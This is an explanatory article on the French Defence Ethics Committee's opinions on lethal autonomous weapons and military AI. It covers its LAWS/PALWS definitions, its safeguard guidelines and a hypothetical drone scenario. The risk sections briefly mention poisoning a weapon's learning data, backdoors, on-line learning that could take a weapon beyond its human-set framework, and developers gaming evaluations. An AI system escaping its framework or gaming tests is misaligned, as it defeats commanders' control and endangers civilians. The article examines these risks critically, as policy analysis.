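# The French Defence Ethics Committee and its opinions on autonomous weapons and military AI

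## What is the Defence Ethics Committee, and why was it asked about autonomous weapons?

The Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) is a standing body of 18 people that advises the French armed forces minister on ethical questions arising from new military technology and changes in the soldier's profession. Its members include officers, civil servants, academics and a neurologist. It meets in private, and its opinions are not binding. In an opinion of 29 April 2021, the Committee rejected lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which it defines as weapons that can change their own rules of operation and act without a commander's assessment of the situation. In the same opinion, it accepted, under conditions, weapons that carry out some of the steps towards a strike by themselves while a human commander stays in charge.

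### Mandate and procedure

Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, created the Committee by a ministerial order signed on 17 July 2019, the Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019), and launched it in Paris on 10 January 2020. Under the order, the Committee contributes to thinking on defence questions and makes any proposals or recommendations on ethics that it finds useful, with new technologies and the changing profession of arms as its named subjects. It may not consider questions directly tied to the conduct of operations or pending court cases that involve the ministry. It may therefore discuss what kinds of weapon French forces should use, but not judge whether a particular strike was right.

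The minister, the chief of the defence staff, the head of the procurement agency (the Direction générale de l'armement, or DGA) and the ministry's secretary-general for administration can each send the Committee a question. Its chair can also take up a subject without a request. Many of the questions have come from the minister. Parly set the first two subjects on launch day. Requests from the minister also led to the 2022 opinion on soldiers' digital tools, as the Committee notes in it, and to the Committee's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, delivered in January 2025.

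A technical section of seven members, whom the chair picks from the full Committee, prepares the file on each question. Members may hear anyone whose testimony would help, and they are cleared to see classified information. The full Committee can deliberate only if two thirds of its eighteen members are present. The opinion then goes to the minister, who decides whether to publish it. The order does not oblige the minister to follow an opinion or reply to it.

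For its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), the committee reviewed the French and international law that applies to weapons, read the existing literature, and met experts and officials. It drew up a general grid for analysing weapon systems instead of judging them one by one. It chose not to limit the study to a fixed period, because the technology changes quickly while weapon systems stay in service for decades, and it asked for the opinion to be updated regularly. The work took nearly sixteen months from Parly's request. In a statement carried by the news site ActuIA when the opinion appeared, the ministry said that it would study the text carefully and that the minister would comment once her departments had absorbed it.

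By December 2025 the Committee had delivered seven opinions, all of them public. Its chair, Bernard Pêcheur, listed their subjects for deputies at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025): the enhanced soldier, ethics in military training, autonomy in lethal weapons, the digital environment of combatants, space power, the place of civilians in defence, and the use of AI by the armed forces. The next opinion was to deal with high-intensity warfare.

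The first of these, on the "enhanced soldier", concerns drugs, implants and other means of improving a soldier's physical or mental performance. Parly asked how far the forces could strengthen soldiers' psychological resilience without reducing their free will, and how much irreversible change to the body they could accept. The Committee answered with 13 guiding principles on when and how France may consider such enhancement, according to a brief from IRSEM (2025), the ministry's strategic research institute.

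### Why autonomous weapons

The Committee originated in a speech that Parly gave on 5 April 2019 at Saclay, a research campus south of Paris. *Intelligence artificielle et défense* (Parly, 2019) set out how the armed forces would adopt AI. Parly promised €100 million a year from 2019 to 2025 for the core technology and a network of 200 specialists by 2023, and named six priority fields, including intelligence, cyber operations, logistics and maintenance. She said AI would go into all French weapon systems. She also addressed "killer robots", which she said were on many people's minds, and described them as weapons that could act without any human supervision, alter the framework of their mission or even assign themselves new missions. She said that no such weapon existed on any battlefield and that France would not deploy one: "Terminator ne défilera pas au 14 juillet" (Terminator will not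 march in the Bastille Day parade). She repeated the line that December in an English-language article for *Defense News* (Parly, 2019).

The minister rejected killer robots and set out three principles for military AI: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of command. In the same speech, she announced the ethics committee as a tool to help with decisions and anticipate problems. The committee's job from the start was therefore to advise on a military AI programme that she had already decided to pursue.

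Her principles rely on the law and on the chain of command, the line of authority that runs from the country's political leaders through the general staff and field commanders to the soldier who fires. French military rules make commanders fully responsible for the orders they give. Soldiers must obey, but superiors may not give orders that break French or international law, and subordinates may not carry them out. Either can be prosecuted for doing so. A weapon that rewrote its own mission would break the chain of command, because it would be acting on instructions that no one in the chain had given.

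International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and rests largely on the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. It requires those who fight to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and take precautions before and during an attack. It also forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury. Each of these duties requires judgement about a particular situation, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether software could ever exercise that judgement.

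States have conducted that dispute mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. France put autonomous weapons on its agenda in 2013. Informal meetings in Geneva led to a formal group of governmental experts with a mandate from 2017, and in the autumn of 2019 the states adopted eleven guiding principles. They remained far apart on what to do next. The minutes of a French parliamentary hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020), describe one camp that wanted disarmament, another around the United States that was very reluctant to accept any framework, and a moderate group led by France and Germany. Russia and China shifted position but consistently opposed binding limits on research. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other members of the Stop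 Killer Robots campaign thought the process too timid.

In *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*, Parly (2020) gave the new Committee its second subject, the ethical rules that should apply to autonomous weapon systems, and asked for first guidance by the summer of 2020. She told the members that fully autonomous weapons were contrary to French principles and that France would never let a machine beyond all human control make life-or-death decisions. But she said that other powers might choose differently, and that France needed the Committee's help to answer "attacks" on military AI, by which she meant criticism, that were already coming at European and international level.

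The defence committee of the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, had also set up a fact-finding mission on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2019, led by two deputies, Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay. They questioned diplomats, roboticists, philosophers, lawyers, manufacturers and campaigners, travelled to Washington and Brussels, and presented their report on 22 July 2020. Some of the people they met had wondered why anyone would study a weapon that did not exist and perhaps never would. The deputies agreed that no such weapon existed. They considered Israel's Iron Dome air defence and the South Korean sentry guns on the border with the North to be automated systems, each designed for one type of threat. Like some of their witnesses, they doubted that any army would want a fully autonomous weapon, because a commander has to be able to take back control of a machine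 at any moment, cancel its orders and set new ones.

The two deputies were at least as worried that the dispute over killer robots might hold back French and European work on military AI and leave France and Europe behind technologically, industrially and strategically. They backed the Franco-German position in Geneva, which combined a political commitment by states with regular review of technical developments. They also accepted that a commander might delegate part of a mission to a machine, but never the decision to fire. By the summer of 2020, the minister and the deputies had both rejected a weapon that nobody had. How much a commander could delegate to the weapons French forces might actually buy was far less settled, and the Committee had the most to add on that question.

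### The members

The order requires the Committee's chair to come from outside the ministry's active staff, and its vice-chair to be either a serving inspector general of the armed forces or a general officer who has left active service. Of the other sixteen members, the chief of the defence staff proposes four, the head of procurement two and the secretary-general two. Six more are outside experts. The minister appoints all members for three-year terms, renewable once.

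Pêcheur has chaired the Committee from the beginning. He made his career at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, and rose to head one of its sections. He also ran the civil service directorate from 1989 to 1994 and later chaired the high committee that reports on soldiers' conditions of service. In 2014 he wrote a report to the President of the Republic, after which lawmakers refused soldiers trade-union rights but allowed them a special kind of professional association. He has long believed that the armed forces need their own legal regime, and the 2021 opinion starts from the same idea.

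In 2021 the committee's other members included two retired generals, Henri Bentégeat, a former chief of the defence staff, and Bernard Thorette, a former head of the army. Four members were serving officers: a rear-admiral, an air force colonel who had commanded a drone squadron, a legal adviser with experience of operations, and the head of the armed forces' medical service. The ministry's own specialists were its director of defence strategy, two armaments experts from the DGA, and the philosopher and jurist Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who directed IRSEM. Three members came from universities: a historian of military ethics, a specialist in the geopolitics of cyberspace, and a professor who held a chair in responsible technology. The remaining members were the neurologist Marie-Germaine Bousser; Catherine Tessier, an engineer at the national aerospace research centre ONERA; a former head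 of the veterans' office; and the president of a mutual bank.

Seven of the eighteen founding members left in 2023. The Ministère des Armées' current *Liste des membres du Comité d'éthique de la défense* shows that their successors often have very similar careers. A rear-admiral, a military doctor, a former head of the veterans' office and a historian with ties to the ministry's archives were each replaced by someone with the same background. Thorette took over as vice-chair. The eleven founding members who stayed included Pêcheur, who was still chair when deputies heard him on 17 December 2025. Parly had named the founding members in December 2019, and the order limits members to two three-year terms, so the eleven reached that limit at about the time of the hearing. It is unclear whether the ministry has since replaced them or extended their terms.

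### How independent is it?

On paper, the committee is not very independent of the minister, who chooses its members, sends it most of the questions that can be traced, receives its answers and controls their publication. According to the biographies in the Ministère des Armées' original *Liste des membres du Comité d'éthique de la défense*, nine of the first eighteen members were serving in the forces or working for the ministry or its research bodies, and two more were retired generals. None came from a humanitarian organisation or from the campaign against autonomous weapons.

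There are still reasons to take the Committee seriously. Outsiders would have had trouble getting access to classified programmes and might not have known what to ask about them. The colonel who commanded drones and the lawyer who advised on operations know first-hand how an order to strike comes about, which matters a good deal to the question of who controls a weapon. Parly told the members she expected real freedom of tone and thought from them, and the ministry called the 2021 opinion "independent" when it came out. A minister might be expected to say such things, so it means more that all seven opinions are public, although the order would have allowed a minister to withhold any of them, and that Pêcheur has answered deputies' questions in hearings open to the press.

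Pêcheur reminded the deputies in 2025 that he had twice resigned from senior posts over disagreements with government policy and would do so again. But he was speaking about another job, monitoring the ministry's plan against sexual violence, which the minister had given him in 2024. He said Parly had created the Committee to spell out ethical challenges, offer options to the authorities, inform citizens, and help the forces keep their operational superiority without giving up their values. He added that she had not created it to punish faults or to cover blind spots in the legal control of the armed forces.

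The 2021 opinion can be read as the work of an in-house adviser. The Committee called the government's refusal of fully autonomous weapons "unquestionably sound", but this endorsement adds little because Parly, the minister, had stated that position to the members on their first day. She had given them no such answer on weapons that handle only some of a commander's tasks, so they had to decide for themselves which tasks a machine may take over, and within what limits.

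## Where does the 2021 opinion draw the line between forbidden and permitted weapons?

The Defence Ethics Committee starts from the claim that no machine sets its own rules. A weapon's autonomy is automation run by software, and people write all the rules in that software, including any that allow the machine to disregard the others. The Committee therefore distrusts words such as "autonomous" and "intelligent" as descriptions of weapons. In philosophy, autonomy is a human being's ability to make their own rules, which no weapon has.

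The Committee keeps the word "autonomy" but uses it as roboticists do. An object has "decision-making autonomy" if it can compute and then carry out non-trivial actions in a changing environment, independently of any person or other machine, within a specification that meets somebody's need. Its designer and user have chosen which tasks to hand over. A weapon could therefore find and strike a target unaided while still doing only what people had specified.

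The Committee's first principle is that autonomy in lethal weapons is a special case, to be judged only in light of the armed forces' constitutional mission, the status and ethics of soldiers, and the strict law that governs combat. This seems to rule out borrowing answers from civilian robotics, although the Committee took its definition of autonomy from that field.

### The two definitions

The Committee's *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie dans les systèmes d’armes létaux* (2021) defines LAWS, in French SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*), by two features that must both be present. They are programmed to be able to change their own rules of operation, especially the rules on engaging targets, beyond a fixed framework of use. They can also compute decisions to act without any situation assessment by the human command. Situation assessment is the reasoning by which a commander weighs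 everything that affects the military situation and decides how to carry out the mission. In the French original, the weapon computes its decisions by means of the same programming that lets it change its rules. The English version omits this link, so its definition is slightly broader.

PALWS are called SALIA in French (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*, literally "lethal weapon system incorporating autonomy"). After assessing the situation, a commander may assign the weapon tasks in critical functions, such as identification, classification, interception and engagement, but remains responsible for the result. The commander may assign these tasks only within limits of time and space and under set conditions. The weapon must also have technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures and misuse and keep commanders from giving up their duties to assess the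 situation and report.

Engagement, the last function on that list, means using force against the target. A PALWS may therefore fire without anyone approving the shot, provided that it cannot compute a lethal decision that would alter its own field of operation. People decide on the mission and its limits. French politicians have often sounded stricter. President Emmanuel Macron said in 2018 that a human being has to decide to give the green light (Jeangène Vilmer, *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). The Committee reserves the term "delegation of authority" for what a commander gives to a subordinate commander, and says that a machine receives only tasks.

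### Sorting real weapons

Some weapons are too simple to count as either LAWS or PALWS. The Committee's examples are a sea mine that detects a warship and a proximity fuze on an air-to-air missile. Each has one main sensor, one main reaction and no decision-making mechanism in the robotics sense, so the Committee calls them automated.

The 2021 opinion excludes all remotely operated systems. The armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE) includes in this category the Reaper drone, which a crew flies over a communications link. The opinion also excludes decision support systems, because they do not themselves fire. It covers cyber weapons if they can kill, for example through an attack on a power plant or a hospital.

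The Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships at close range, is hard to classify. Once in service, it detects, classifies and engages targets without human intervention. The Committee describes weapons of this kind as working within a predetermined and limited framework. It never labels the Phalanx, but apparently considers it a PALWS, because it discusses the gun among the risks of PALWS, as an example of how hard it might be to establish who was responsible if one destroyed a harmless aircraft. Jeangène Vilmer, who sat on the Committee, instead groups some air defence systems with mines. He calls them automated because they always react in the same way to the same stimulus, in surroundings that do not change. By that reasoning, the Phalanx might not be a PALWS. His examples of PALWS include the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which are loitering munitions (drones that wait over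 an area before diving on a target), and the American drone ship Sea Hunter.

A weapon that rewrote its own rules of engagement and operated outside its framework would be a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). No existing weapon fits this description.

*Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (De Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020) draws the boundary elsewhere, defining LAWS as weapons that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The definition does not mention changing rules, and read literally, it might well cover the Phalanx. But the two deputies distinguished autonomy from automation, which they took to mean action programmed in advance. Since they classed Iron Dome as automated, they would presumably have classed the Phalanx the same way.

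The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, uses a much broader definition. Its *Position du CICR sur les systèmes d’armes autonomes*, issued on 12 May 2021, thirteen days after the French opinion, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone activates the weapon, it fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user does not choose the particular target and does not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

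| Weapon | Defence Ethics Committee | de Ganay and Gouttefarde | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | Automated | Automated | Rudimentary autonomous weapon |
| Reaper drone | Remotely operated, outside the opinion | Not LAWS | Not autonomous, because an operator chooses the target |
| Phalanx | Apparently PALWS | Automated, by implication | Autonomous |
| Weapon that rewrites its engagement rules | LAWS | LAWS | Autonomous, and unpredictable enough to ban |

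The table omits the proximity fuze because the ICRC does not discuss it. If a pilot fires a missile at a chosen aircraft, the fuze would presumably fall outside the ICRC's definition, since a person selected the target.

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also to ban any that target people. It would regulate the rest by limiting their targets, area, duration and situations of use, and by requiring human supervision. The ICRC and French positions are fairly similar for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, but they differ sharply over a weapon that hunts enemy soldiers, which the ICRC would prohibit and the Committee would consider under conditions. In an appendix, the Committee notes that the ICRC counts as autonomous some weapons that French doctrine calls semi-autonomous, and that the difference matters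 for certain weapons already in service.

### Four reasons for refusing LAWS

Two of the Committee's reasons for rejecting LAWS are that they would break the chain of command and that they would contradict the constitutional principle of free disposal of the armed forces (*libre disposition de la force armée*). The Committee derives this principle from Articles 5, 15, 20 and 21 of the Constitution. If a weapon could act outside the framework its commander had set, the President and the government would no longer determine what their own forces did.

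Both arguments are sound, but they depend heavily on the Committee's definition of LAWS as weapons that can act beyond their framework and without a commander's assessment. It is unsurprising that weapons defined this way escape command. Neither argument counts against a weapon that fires by itself inside its framework.

The third reason is that LAWS would give no assurance of compliance with IHL. The Committee imagines a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. The right decision depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals in the surroundings. Soldiers do not always resolve this dilemma in the same way, and the Committee considers programming a response to it a serious technical challenge. This reason most directly concerns the people a weapon might kill, but it does not distinguish LAWS from PALWS very clearly. A PALWS permitted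 to engage people in a town would have the same difficulty. The Committee could reply that a commander can confine a PALWS to places where the problem rarely arises, such as the open sea, and that nobody could count on a LAWS to stay there. That is a good reply, but it makes the choice of framework at least as important as the type of weapon.

The last reason is that LAWS would go against military ethics, which commits French soldiers to honour, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force. The Committee thinks that letting a machine open fire could provoke a crisis of identity or cohesion in the forces, and that citizens might withdraw their support. It cites no survey of soldiers or the public on either point. The dignity it means here is that of French soldiers, whereas the ICRC is at least as concerned with the dignity of the people whom sensors and software would select to be killed.

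The ethical argument is also difficult to confine to LAWS. The Committee says that assigning certain functions to PALWS, which can include engagement, is not in itself contrary to military honour or to soldiers' dignity. But if letting a machine open fire dishonours soldiers, limiting when and where it may fire does not obviously remove the dishonour. With those limits, there is still an officer who took the decision and must answer for it. The Committee still considers it fair to ask whether targeting and opening fire are special functions, and wants a risk analysis that includes ethical principles to decide whether a PALWS may have them.

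Under its third principle, the Committee extends the refusal to manufacturing and exporting LAWS, but not to research. In its fourth, it asks France to continue research on military AI and weapon automation so that the country does not fall behind, can counter an enemy's development of LAWS, and can defend itself if a hostile state or terrorist group uses them. Such use is "likely" in the English text but only "not improbable" in the French. The Committee wants strict ethical and legal rules for this research because it foresees a gradual slide towards weapons that could escape human control. Its sixth principle is that no future refusal of LAWS, in French or international law, should extend to automating low-level functions or to PALWS, as long as human command remains in place. The Committee wants France to win other states over to this position on the terms of a future treaty.

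### The case for PALWS

The Committee groups the expected benefits of PALWS under the "5 Ps": performance, pertinence, precision, protection and permanence. Performance mainly concerns speed and numbers. The time between detecting a threat and neutralising it is shrinking, and missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, which French planners expected to be mature by 2030, would shrink it further. A swarm of small armed drones could present more targets than human gunners can handle. PALWS could also help watch areas as large as the Sahel, and could keep French forces able to fight alongside allies who adopt similar weapons.

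The Committee uses "pertinence" to mean coping with large amounts of sensor data and getting through heavily defended airspace or networks. Precision would come from considering more factors when identifying a target or estimating harm to civilians, and from relieving soldiers of fatigue and stress. Protection means using robots to clear roads of improvised bombs, enter contaminated ground or guard bases day and night. Permanence means that machines can stay at sea, in the air or on the ground longer than people can.

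These benefits are forecasts and examples, without trial results or measurements. The argument from speed is the strongest, because no remote operator can approve each shot against a large enough salvo. Several of the other benefits do not obviously require a weapon that fires by itself. For example, a decision support system can sort data, and a robot that clears a road need not choose human targets. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons instead make targeting less precise, because the user decides in general terms and knows less about the eventual target. It adds that armed forces could still use new technology for accuracy if states restricted autonomy. The Committee weighs the 5 Ps against a long list of risks and accepts PALWS only with guarantees.

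### Does the line hold?

The forbidden class may contain almost nothing. The Committee reports in a footnote that some experts consider a system's ability to modify its own programming an oxymoron, because a human would have made it possible and it would therefore be part of the program. The Committee's own starting point, that people write every rule, leads to the same conclusion, since a weapon that changes its rules would be following another rule that people wrote. The definition of LAWS avoids the paradox by covering weapons whose makers have deliberately given them this ability, so such a weapon is at least logically possible. But Jeangène Vilmer, like the two deputies, thinks that no one really wants a fully autonomous weapon. His reason is that it would be unpredictable.

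A weapon that can change its own rules is not necessarily a LAWS. In paragraph 118 of the opinion, the Committee accepts that a PALWS may carry machine-learning software that can change its own rules, or those of another PALWS, during a mission, as long as the chain of command prevails. Yet Jeangène Vilmer distinguishes PALWS from LAWS on the ground that PALWS cannot change their own rules. The two positions are compatible only if a PALWS can adapt how it works within its framework but, unlike a LAWS, cannot change the framework itself. The Committee probably meant this, and it is the more useful test, but the Committee does not state it explicitly.

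In paragraph 55, the Committee declines to rule out exceptional cases in which overriding a weapon's specifications would bring an operational advantage and a commander might find it acceptable. It gives no example. It concludes that, since commanders may have reasons to cross the line between permitted and forbidden weapons, the line cannot depend on their good conduct alone. Under the fifth principle, the human's role in certain critical functions makes LAWS and PALWS different in kind, but the distinction must also rest on technical or organisational safeguards, which may be devices, qualification and certification procedures, or design features.

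Pierre Pribetich, a deputy, calls the French criterion excessively formal and open to circumvention in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)* (2026). He wrote the report for the National Assembly's European affairs committee in support of a binding treaty. He argues that any fixed threshold gives states a reason to build weapons just below it and to keep the ability to raise their autonomy quickly, which they would be sure to do in a war. He compares this, with reservations, to thresholds in the nuclear field. He would rather ask whether human control is real and whether anyone can identify who exercised it.

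The fifth principle answers part of this. It is harder to remove a lock that engineers have built into a weapon and certified than to ignore an instruction in a manual. But a change of orders can remove organisational safeguards, and the ICRC points out that a software upgrade, or even a change of doctrine, could let many remotely controlled weapons apply force autonomously. A foreign government would have trouble detecting this. The principle is therefore much more useful to French engineers and officers than to states that do not trust one another.

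Readers can easily misplace the line, as Pribetich does. He describes PALWS as leaving the final decision to engage to a human, but the Committee's definition does not require this. In the debate on his report, he gave a guided missile as an example of a PALWS, but a missile that homes in on a target somebody has chosen has little in common with a weapon that selects its own.

The fullest published defence comes from Jeangène Vilmer, who wrote in a personal capacity a few weeks after the Committee delivered the opinion. He raised the main objection himself, that France might be rejecting weapons nobody ever wanted and thereby legitimising those that armies do want. He called this a legitimate concern but denied that the Committee had any such intention. He argued that autonomy will enter weapons by degrees, although people tend to assume that a weapon is either autonomous or not. A narrow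 definition of LAWS keeps them apart from remotely operated and supervised weapons, which is useful because some states have exploited the difficulty of defining LAWS to obstruct the UN talks. It also moves the discussion to PALWS, which he thought could still be ethically problematic.

His defence is more persuasive about the Committee's intentions than about the effect of its opinion. If other states accepted the sixth principle, a treaty could ban LAWS without restricting any PALWS. His appeal to degrees is also hard to reconcile with the Committee's insistence on a difference in kind. However, he thought the legitimacy of a PALWS depends on the criteria it meets, from the commander's orders to the training of its users, and not merely on its falling on the permitted side of the line.

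## What safeguards does the Committee ask for, and how did its later AI opinions extend them?

The Defence Ethics Committee accepts partially autonomous weapons (PALWS), but spends about four pages of its 2021 opinion on how they could still go badly wrong.

Several of the risks come from machine learning. Software that learns from data finds correlations that are mostly meaningless to humans, so nobody may be able to explain why the weapon picked a particular target. If the software keeps learning during a mission, it could behave in ways nobody intended, outside its framework of use (the target, area, time, constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set). New features could also arrive before anyone has trained soldiers to use them.

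After an accident with a gun such as the Phalanx, investigators would have to ask who chose to use it in those surroundings, whether that person knew the error was possible, whether doctrine allowed the deployment, and whether the designers had documented the risk. An outsider might also be to blame, since attackers could poison the data a weapon learns from, plant a backdoor in its software or take control of it remotely. The Committee thinks such attacks would be easier if no human had the final say over opening fire.

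The remaining risks mostly concern the people around the weapon. Soldiers who work with automated systems pay less attention and notice fewer errors, and they may come to trust the machine blindly or lose confidence in their own ability to take over. They may also feel detached from killing in which they play little part. Faster weapons could make a conflict escalate. Since PALWS put no soldier's life at risk, political leaders and commanders could be tempted to use them when the situation does not justify it.

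Good engineering makes this temptation worse, because a weapon that endangers nobody on the French side is more attractive when it is reliable. The guidelines contain little to counter it beyond a request that the ministry prepare strategic leaders and inform public authorities of the ethical issues.

### The "5 Cs"

The Committee answers these risks with 25 guidelines: one on method, two on research, eight on use, nine on design and five on training. It groups the safeguards under the "5 Cs" of command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. They rest on its second principle (P2), that humans must always remain responsible for designing, deploying and using decision-making autonomy in lethal weapons, whether or not the weapon is called autonomous. A PALWS is a thing and cannot be held responsible, so those who authorise its use stay liable if that use breaks the law of armed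 conflict or French criminal law.

It is harder to say who would be guilty of which crime. The Committee reprints the relevant law in an appendix but does not explain how it would apply to a PALWS. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a crime normally requires intent and knowledge. Commanders also answer for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but it is not obvious that anyone commits a crime when a weapon malfunctions. French law is somewhat broader. It can punish people who helped create a dangerous situation if they deliberately broke a safety duty or exposed others to a serious risk they must have known about. If programmers, testers and a commander all contributed to an honest mistake, possibly none of them would be guilty even under French law.

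In Guideline G11, the Committee asks for a formal map of who is responsible for what in the definition, design, development, qualification and use of each PALWS. The map would not bind a court, but it would show investigators whom to question.

G5 to G9 concern command. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission, and it must evaluate the consequences of every lethal action (G5). It sets a framework for each mission, and the weapon should never be able to leave that framework without the chain of command's intervention (G6). In an emergency, the chain of command must receive an alert and explicitly validate any new framework (G7). One PALWS may not give another a mission outside the original framework without prior validation (G8). In G9, the Committee asks for clear conditions on learning during a mission. It would prefer to keep machine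 learning off-line, so that people control both the data and the changes to the weapon, but it does not forbid on-line learning.

Risk control means testing these weapons technically and operationally before they enter service and throughout their life, then passing on what soldiers learn from using them. The Committee wants procurement officials to consider at each phase of a programme whether the weapon would distance soldiers from combat, weaken human control or leave France dependent on others.

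Compliance chiefly concerns Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. France carries out this legal review during a weapon's preparation, production and operational use, and repeats it when changes to the weapon could undermine the earlier finding. The Committee wants a complete review whenever developers build decision-making autonomy into a lethal weapon, and in G15 it asks for methods suited to the new difficulties.

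In another appendix, the Committee suggests questions for reviewers. Should the weapon be able to fire without human intervention? If so, should it be able to fire at people or only at enemy systems? How late can commanders cancel its action? What must it do if the target or the harm to civilians is uncertain? These are good questions, but the Committee does not say which answers should disqualify a weapon.

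Competence covers training for everyone from recruits to theatre commanders, and awareness of the risks among engineers and diplomats. It also includes the means to intervene. G17 asks for mechanisms that keep humans in control, including emergency deactivation if necessary. The Committee regards an off switch as only one possible safeguard, alongside constant communication, geographical tracking, a command to abort and return to base, orders that need confirmation by two different means, and self-destruction when the link fails.

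Confidence in a weapon depends mainly on qualification, the formal process of establishing that it does what its specification requires. In G18, the Committee asks for a clear process for critical functions, and for qualifications that allow investigation after an incident. Functions that could have a large effect and receive little supervision need the most extensive testing. The Committee also distinguishes a change of mission, which commanders may order, from a change in the weapon's field of employment, which must go through a regulated technical and operational process.

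### An invented example

Suppose a commander sends six armed drones over a desert valley from six to eight in the morning to destroy mobile rocket launchers. At ten to eight, one drone detects a lorry that its software classifies as a launcher. The lorry is two kilometres outside the valley and heading for a village.

By this point, the ministry should have mapped who is responsible for the drones (G11), lawyers should have reviewed the drones (G15), and engineers should have qualified the drones' software for, say, open desert (G18). The valley, the two hours and the target type make up the framework that G6 requires.

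The drone can only report what it has found and may not fire. Under G6, it should not be able to leave its framework by itself, which suggests a software lock as well as an instruction. G8 also forbids it to assign the lorry to a second drone nearer the road without prior validation.

The commander must now decide whether to extend the area and, if necessary, the time. G7 requires explicit validation, so silence cannot count as approval. If the commander approves and the drone strikes, G5 requires an evaluation of the consequences.

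Extending the area by two kilometres looks like a change of mission, but fighting in the village may be a new field of employment for drones that engineers qualified for open desert. G18 would then require a formal process, which nobody could complete in ten minutes. The Committee does not explain how to tell a change of mission from a change in the field of employment.

If the radio link fails before the commander answers, the lorry probably gets away. The joint doctrine for semi-autonomous systems, which the Committee reproduces, requires a weapon that unintentionally loses communication to keep strictly to the last framework it received, which may mean returning or waiting on standby. A remote off switch would also fail without the link, so the drones would need some safeguard on board. If a drone had learned during the flight to recognise launchers under a new kind of camouflage, whether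 it would be allowed to act on that would depend on conditions that G9 calls for but does not specify.

The guidelines are much less clear about what makes the commander's validation meaningful. The Committee says soldiers need relevant information to follow the mission, predict what the system will do next and take over. But it sets no minimum time for a decision, no list of what a commander must see, and no limit on how many requests one officer may handle at once. If the lorry is ninety seconds from the village, a commander could approve the strike after glancing at a blurred image and still comply with G7.

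The same worry is central to *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, in which Chateigner (2026) asks whether responsible human judgement can survive when commanders delegate critical functions to opaque algorithms. After a counterfactual analysis of eight cases between 1988 and 2025, Chateigner concludes that no single safeguard is enough. Chateigner proposes remedies including named accountability roles, which G11 resembles, and audits against undisclosed benchmarks, because developers can game the usual evaluations. The Committee's guidelines contain no such hidden tests, although G18 depends heavily on the quality of testing.

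A larger gap is that the Committee sets no maximum size or duration for a framework, although it closely regulates departures from one. If the commander had set an area fifty kilometres wide and allowed the whole day, the lorry would have been inside it, and the drone could have fired without anyone's approval. The Committee also leaves the degree of control to commanders for each weapon and situation, and a commander who expects to be short of time has good reason to set wide limits.

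### Decision support and the 2022 opinion

The 2021 opinion does not cover decision support systems, such as a program at headquarters that recommends a strike to an officer, who then fires. The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'environnement numérique des combattants* (2022), an opinion on soldiers' digital tools, covers them instead. The minister requested it on 18 January 2021 and received it on 13 April 2022. It contains five principles and 17 recommendations, and its scope ranges from targeting aids to soldiers' own phones but excludes offensive cyber operations.

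Much of its analysis of human control repeats the 2021 opinion almost word for word. The Committee adds that a soldier's sense of responsibility is especially likely to weaken when a machine takes over much of the soldier's work, particularly in decision support. If so, a tool that cannot fire may still weaken human control over firing, and a ban on LAWS would not prevent this. However, the evidence is thin. The only figure for digital dependence comes from a poll in which 60% of respondents said they could not go a day without their phones.

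The Committee recommends that designers treat the human and the machine as one system from the start, and study effects such as distancing and reduced vigilance. It wants qualification to cover both together, because a tired operator may still make bad decisions with accurate software. It also wants soldiers to practise making decisions with degraded digital tools.

The Committee recommends (R8) that commanders decide how much human error they will accept when a soldier's judgement contradicts the system's output. This matters because digital logs make it easy to ask afterwards what would have happened if the soldier had followed the system. A soldier who expects to be blamed only for overruling it will usually follow it.

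The Committee follows existing French doctrine on legal review. A digital tool needs an Article 36 review if it can damage or destroy an enemy system or capability, either by itself or through a weapon into which it is fully integrated. A program that recommends targets to a human staff but has no direct connection to a weapon could therefore escape review.

### The 2025 opinion on AI

The Committee's January 2025 *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* covers military AI as a whole. The Committee interviewed civilian and military figures and visited units that develop or use the technology. It set out nine principles and twelve recommendations, which the English version calls guidelines.

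| Purpose | Principles | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful force | 1: Use force only on recognised legal grounds. 2: Involve the whole nation in defence. 3: Fight with just means as well as a just cause. 4: Apply IHL and French law to military AI. | 1: Adapt legal reviews to the risks of AI. |
| Research and medicine | 5: Combine research with ethical reflection. 6: Respect medical ethics and clinicians' decisions. | None |
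| Design and testing | 7: Tie each system to defined uses, and test and approve it for them. | 2: Match qualification to benefits and risks. 3: Control training and test data, while staying interoperable with allies. 5: Study ergonomics in real conditions. |
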